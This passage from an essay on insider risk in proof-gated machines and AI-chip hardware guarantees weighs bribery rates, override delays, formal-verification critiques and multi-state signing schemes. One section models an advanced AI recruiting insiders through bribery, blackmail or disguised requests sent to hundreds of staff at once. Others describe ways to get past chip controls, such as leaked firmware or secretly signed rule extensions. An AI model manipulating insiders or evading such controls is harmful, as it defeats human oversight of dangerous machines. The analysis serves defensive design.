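The compromise rates come mostly from people whose corrupt acts look like their ordinary work, such as the border officer at San Ysidro. An override of a proof-gated machine could be far easier to notice. If staff request an override six times a year, and the machine logs each request and waits three days before carrying it out, an outside team can examine every request in that time. If the reviewers stopped four out of five corrupt requests, the 5 per cent risk would fall to 1 per cent.

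This works only for overrides that are rare. A DNA synthesiser in a vaccine laboratory might need exemptions every week, and the officer who grants them would be in much the same position as a customs inspector. Rare exceptions can also become common, as they did among the nurses in Udaipur, whose "exempt days" multiplied once their pay depended on them.

Higher stakes, by contrast, would make bribery and coercion more likely. Officers at one Baltimore jail took bribes of about $500, while the attackers on Brazil's payment system used one employee's login to steal hundreds of millions of reais. Someone who wanted a machine to make a pathogen, or to train a forbidden AI system, might offer an insider millions. There seems to be no good evidence on how acceptance rises with the size of the offer, so a rate measured where bribes are small could be much too low. Large stakes would also make taking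 hostages more worthwhile, though a three-day delay would force a gang to hold them that long.

The rates from customs and prisons seem a fair guide for routine exemptions. They are little more than a starting point for a rare override, because an outside review could make the true risk much lower and a very large bribe could make it much higher.

### An AI that does the recruiting

Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to bribe, blackmail or persuade the people who hold dangerous powers. A system that is good at winning arguments or raising money for charity might still be bad at persuading guards to betray their employer, so the figures below are only illustrations.

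In the recruitment model, an AI that doubled acceptance from 5 to 10 per cent would raise the briber's chance of success from 9 to 17 per cent. Halving the share who report would have the same effect and might be easier, because people don't report a bribe they don't recognise. A persuasive system could disguise its request as an instruction from head office or a favour to an ally. John Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth with a story of that kind.

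The number of people a briber can approach may matter more than how persuasive the briber is. A human briber usually asks one person at a time, because each approach risks arrest. An AI system run from abroad could approach all 500 people in the same hour. At the original rates, about 25 would accept and 250 would report the approach. If any one of the 25 can use the override immediately, the damage may be done before the security office reads the reports. A delay before the override takes effect defeats this plan, provided that a report of bribery freezes every pending request.

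An attacker who only wants to stop legitimate overrides could trigger a freeze by sending staff a few fake bribe offers for them to report. Somebody would then need the authority to lift the freeze, and that person would be another target.

### Does a proof remove the problem or move it?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable basis for control. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, the two conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated in some way. A sufficiently capable adversary may find that way.

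Critics doubt that the axioms can describe the world well enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that when you prove safety relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. He thinks a DNA synthesiser that proves its products safe for humans would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He isn't hostile to the method, and he maintains a popular tool for testing whether programs have the properties their authors want.

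Andrew Dickson makes similar objections in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software but not the landing. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or secret back doors. This is a practical worry, because Eddie Tipton's lottery machines ran a different file from the one the inspectors had approved.

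Nora Ammann, who works on these methods, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking each protein it makes against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate a whole body. She accepts that a full defence built on this idea is beyond present abilities. She would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to address Dickson's question about the machine's identity.

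This is a good answer to the demand for perfect models, but Ammann notes that her test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Researchers would want exemptions for those, so a more cautious specification could mean more overrides and more insiders with the power to grant them.

Omohundro has given a simpler answer to the biological objection. The synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has judged it safe, and would not need to prove anything about biology. Engineers could build such a synthesiser much sooner. But the safety of the DNA would then depend on the people who sign, as it does with SecureDNA's exemptions.

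The two sides disagree less about insiders than about biology. Ammann writes that the approach is "less suited for problems that depend on individual humans' actions", except where large numbers of people average out, which a handful of key-holders don't. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that a proof moves the problem therefore seems right here. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because the problem is easier to guard against with seven signers, who act rarely and in the open, than with thousands of operators.

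### A rule nobody can correct

A designer could remove the override, leaving nobody to bribe, but the machine would then apply its specification permanently, mistakes included. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody discovers a serious error in the specification, and the same chance that an override, if there is one, is used corruptly. Over ten years, each has a 40 per cent chance of happening at least once, so the choice depends on which would do more harm. A corrupt override is probably worse for a machine that can release a pathogen, but a wrong rule that nobody can override could be worse for one that controls a hospital's oxygen.

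Separating the power to stop a machine from the power to make it do something forbidden would partly solve the problem. One person could be allowed to stop the machine immediately, since bribing that person would usually cause an interruption at worst. Making the machine do something forbidden could require several signatures and a delay. This works well for a synthesiser, but not for machines whose interruption is itself the disaster, such as the hospital's.

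Designers of AI chips face the same choice. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a minimum level of service that no later update could take away, which would protect a chip's owner from abusive rules. The higher this minimum is, the less any later rule can achieve, but a very low minimum is hardly worth having. They also point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in this permanent part without the users' cooperation.

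Another option is a ratchet, a system whose rules can only become more permissive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that this could work if governments began with very strict rules after a serious accident. Users could decline any update they disliked, so they would have no reason to fear one, but they could also decline a fix to a rule that had failed to block what it should.

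### Who signs the rules for a chip?

These chip proposals are the most detailed attempt so far to divide control over a machine of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world. A sealed case holds both and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. Some of its checks would be cruder than a mathematical proof, but they raise the same question of who can change what the processor allows. Petrie and colleagues leave this open, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

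For an international agreement, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends three rules:

- Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign each new set of rules.
- Each set expires after a period such as three months, and chips that have not installed a valid one stop working.
- A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules if they can't all agree on new ones.

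The third rule exists because, without it, a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A shutdown would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips. Extensions prevent the shutdown, but the same state could still veto an update that fixes the flaw.

If one approver is enough to grant an extension, a state could also cheat in a different way. It could join the others in signing stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and use it in its own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that newer rules existed. One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, though with three approvers, any two could then threaten to shut down the third. Another is to keep each approver's signing key inside a similar sealed device that numbers everything it signs and won't produce two conflicting approvals,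 but the details still need research.

The proposals specify how many states must approve, but individual officials hold the states' keys. Suppose there are three approvers, each with ten officials who can use its key alone, and 0.1 per cent of officials turn corrupt each year. A new set of rules would need all three keys, and a briber's chance of finding a corrupt official for each would be about one in a million a year. If extending the old rules takes any two keys, the chance is 0.03 per cent, and if it takes any one, 3 per cent. A briber who knows of a flaw in the old rules would therefore try to get them extended. Each state would be wise to require several officials for its own signature. These figures leave out officials who act on a government's secret orders, because they aren't corrupt in this sense.

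States might instead vote, with k of n votes needed for a change. A major state would then probably insist on holding more than n − k votes, enough to block any rule by itself, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that impair the chips it uses most.

Some insiders could defeat the chips without signing anything. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip case whose physical properties generate a secret key. The chip needs the key to decrypt its firmware, the basic software it runs on, and tampering with the case destroys the key. But one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a working copy of the firmware, and a single leak would let an attacker unlock every chip he has. Petrie and Aarne also list the theft of authorisation keys as a threat.

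They expect a company cheating domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. Yet they note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's scheme to cheat emissions tests. They think a government could use hundreds of specialists. Petrie and colleagues mention rewards for whistleblowers as a supplement to the hardware, which fits Tirole's reasoning. But an engineer who exposes a state's secret programme may need safe passage abroad more than money.

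The list of approvers needs the most protection. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures they need. Someone who bought enough signatures once could use them to appoint new signers and would never have to bribe anyone again. The scheme would also let different kinds of update require different numbers of signatures, so a change to the list could require every signature and a long public delay. But then nobody could replace an approver who lost their key or refused to cooperate.
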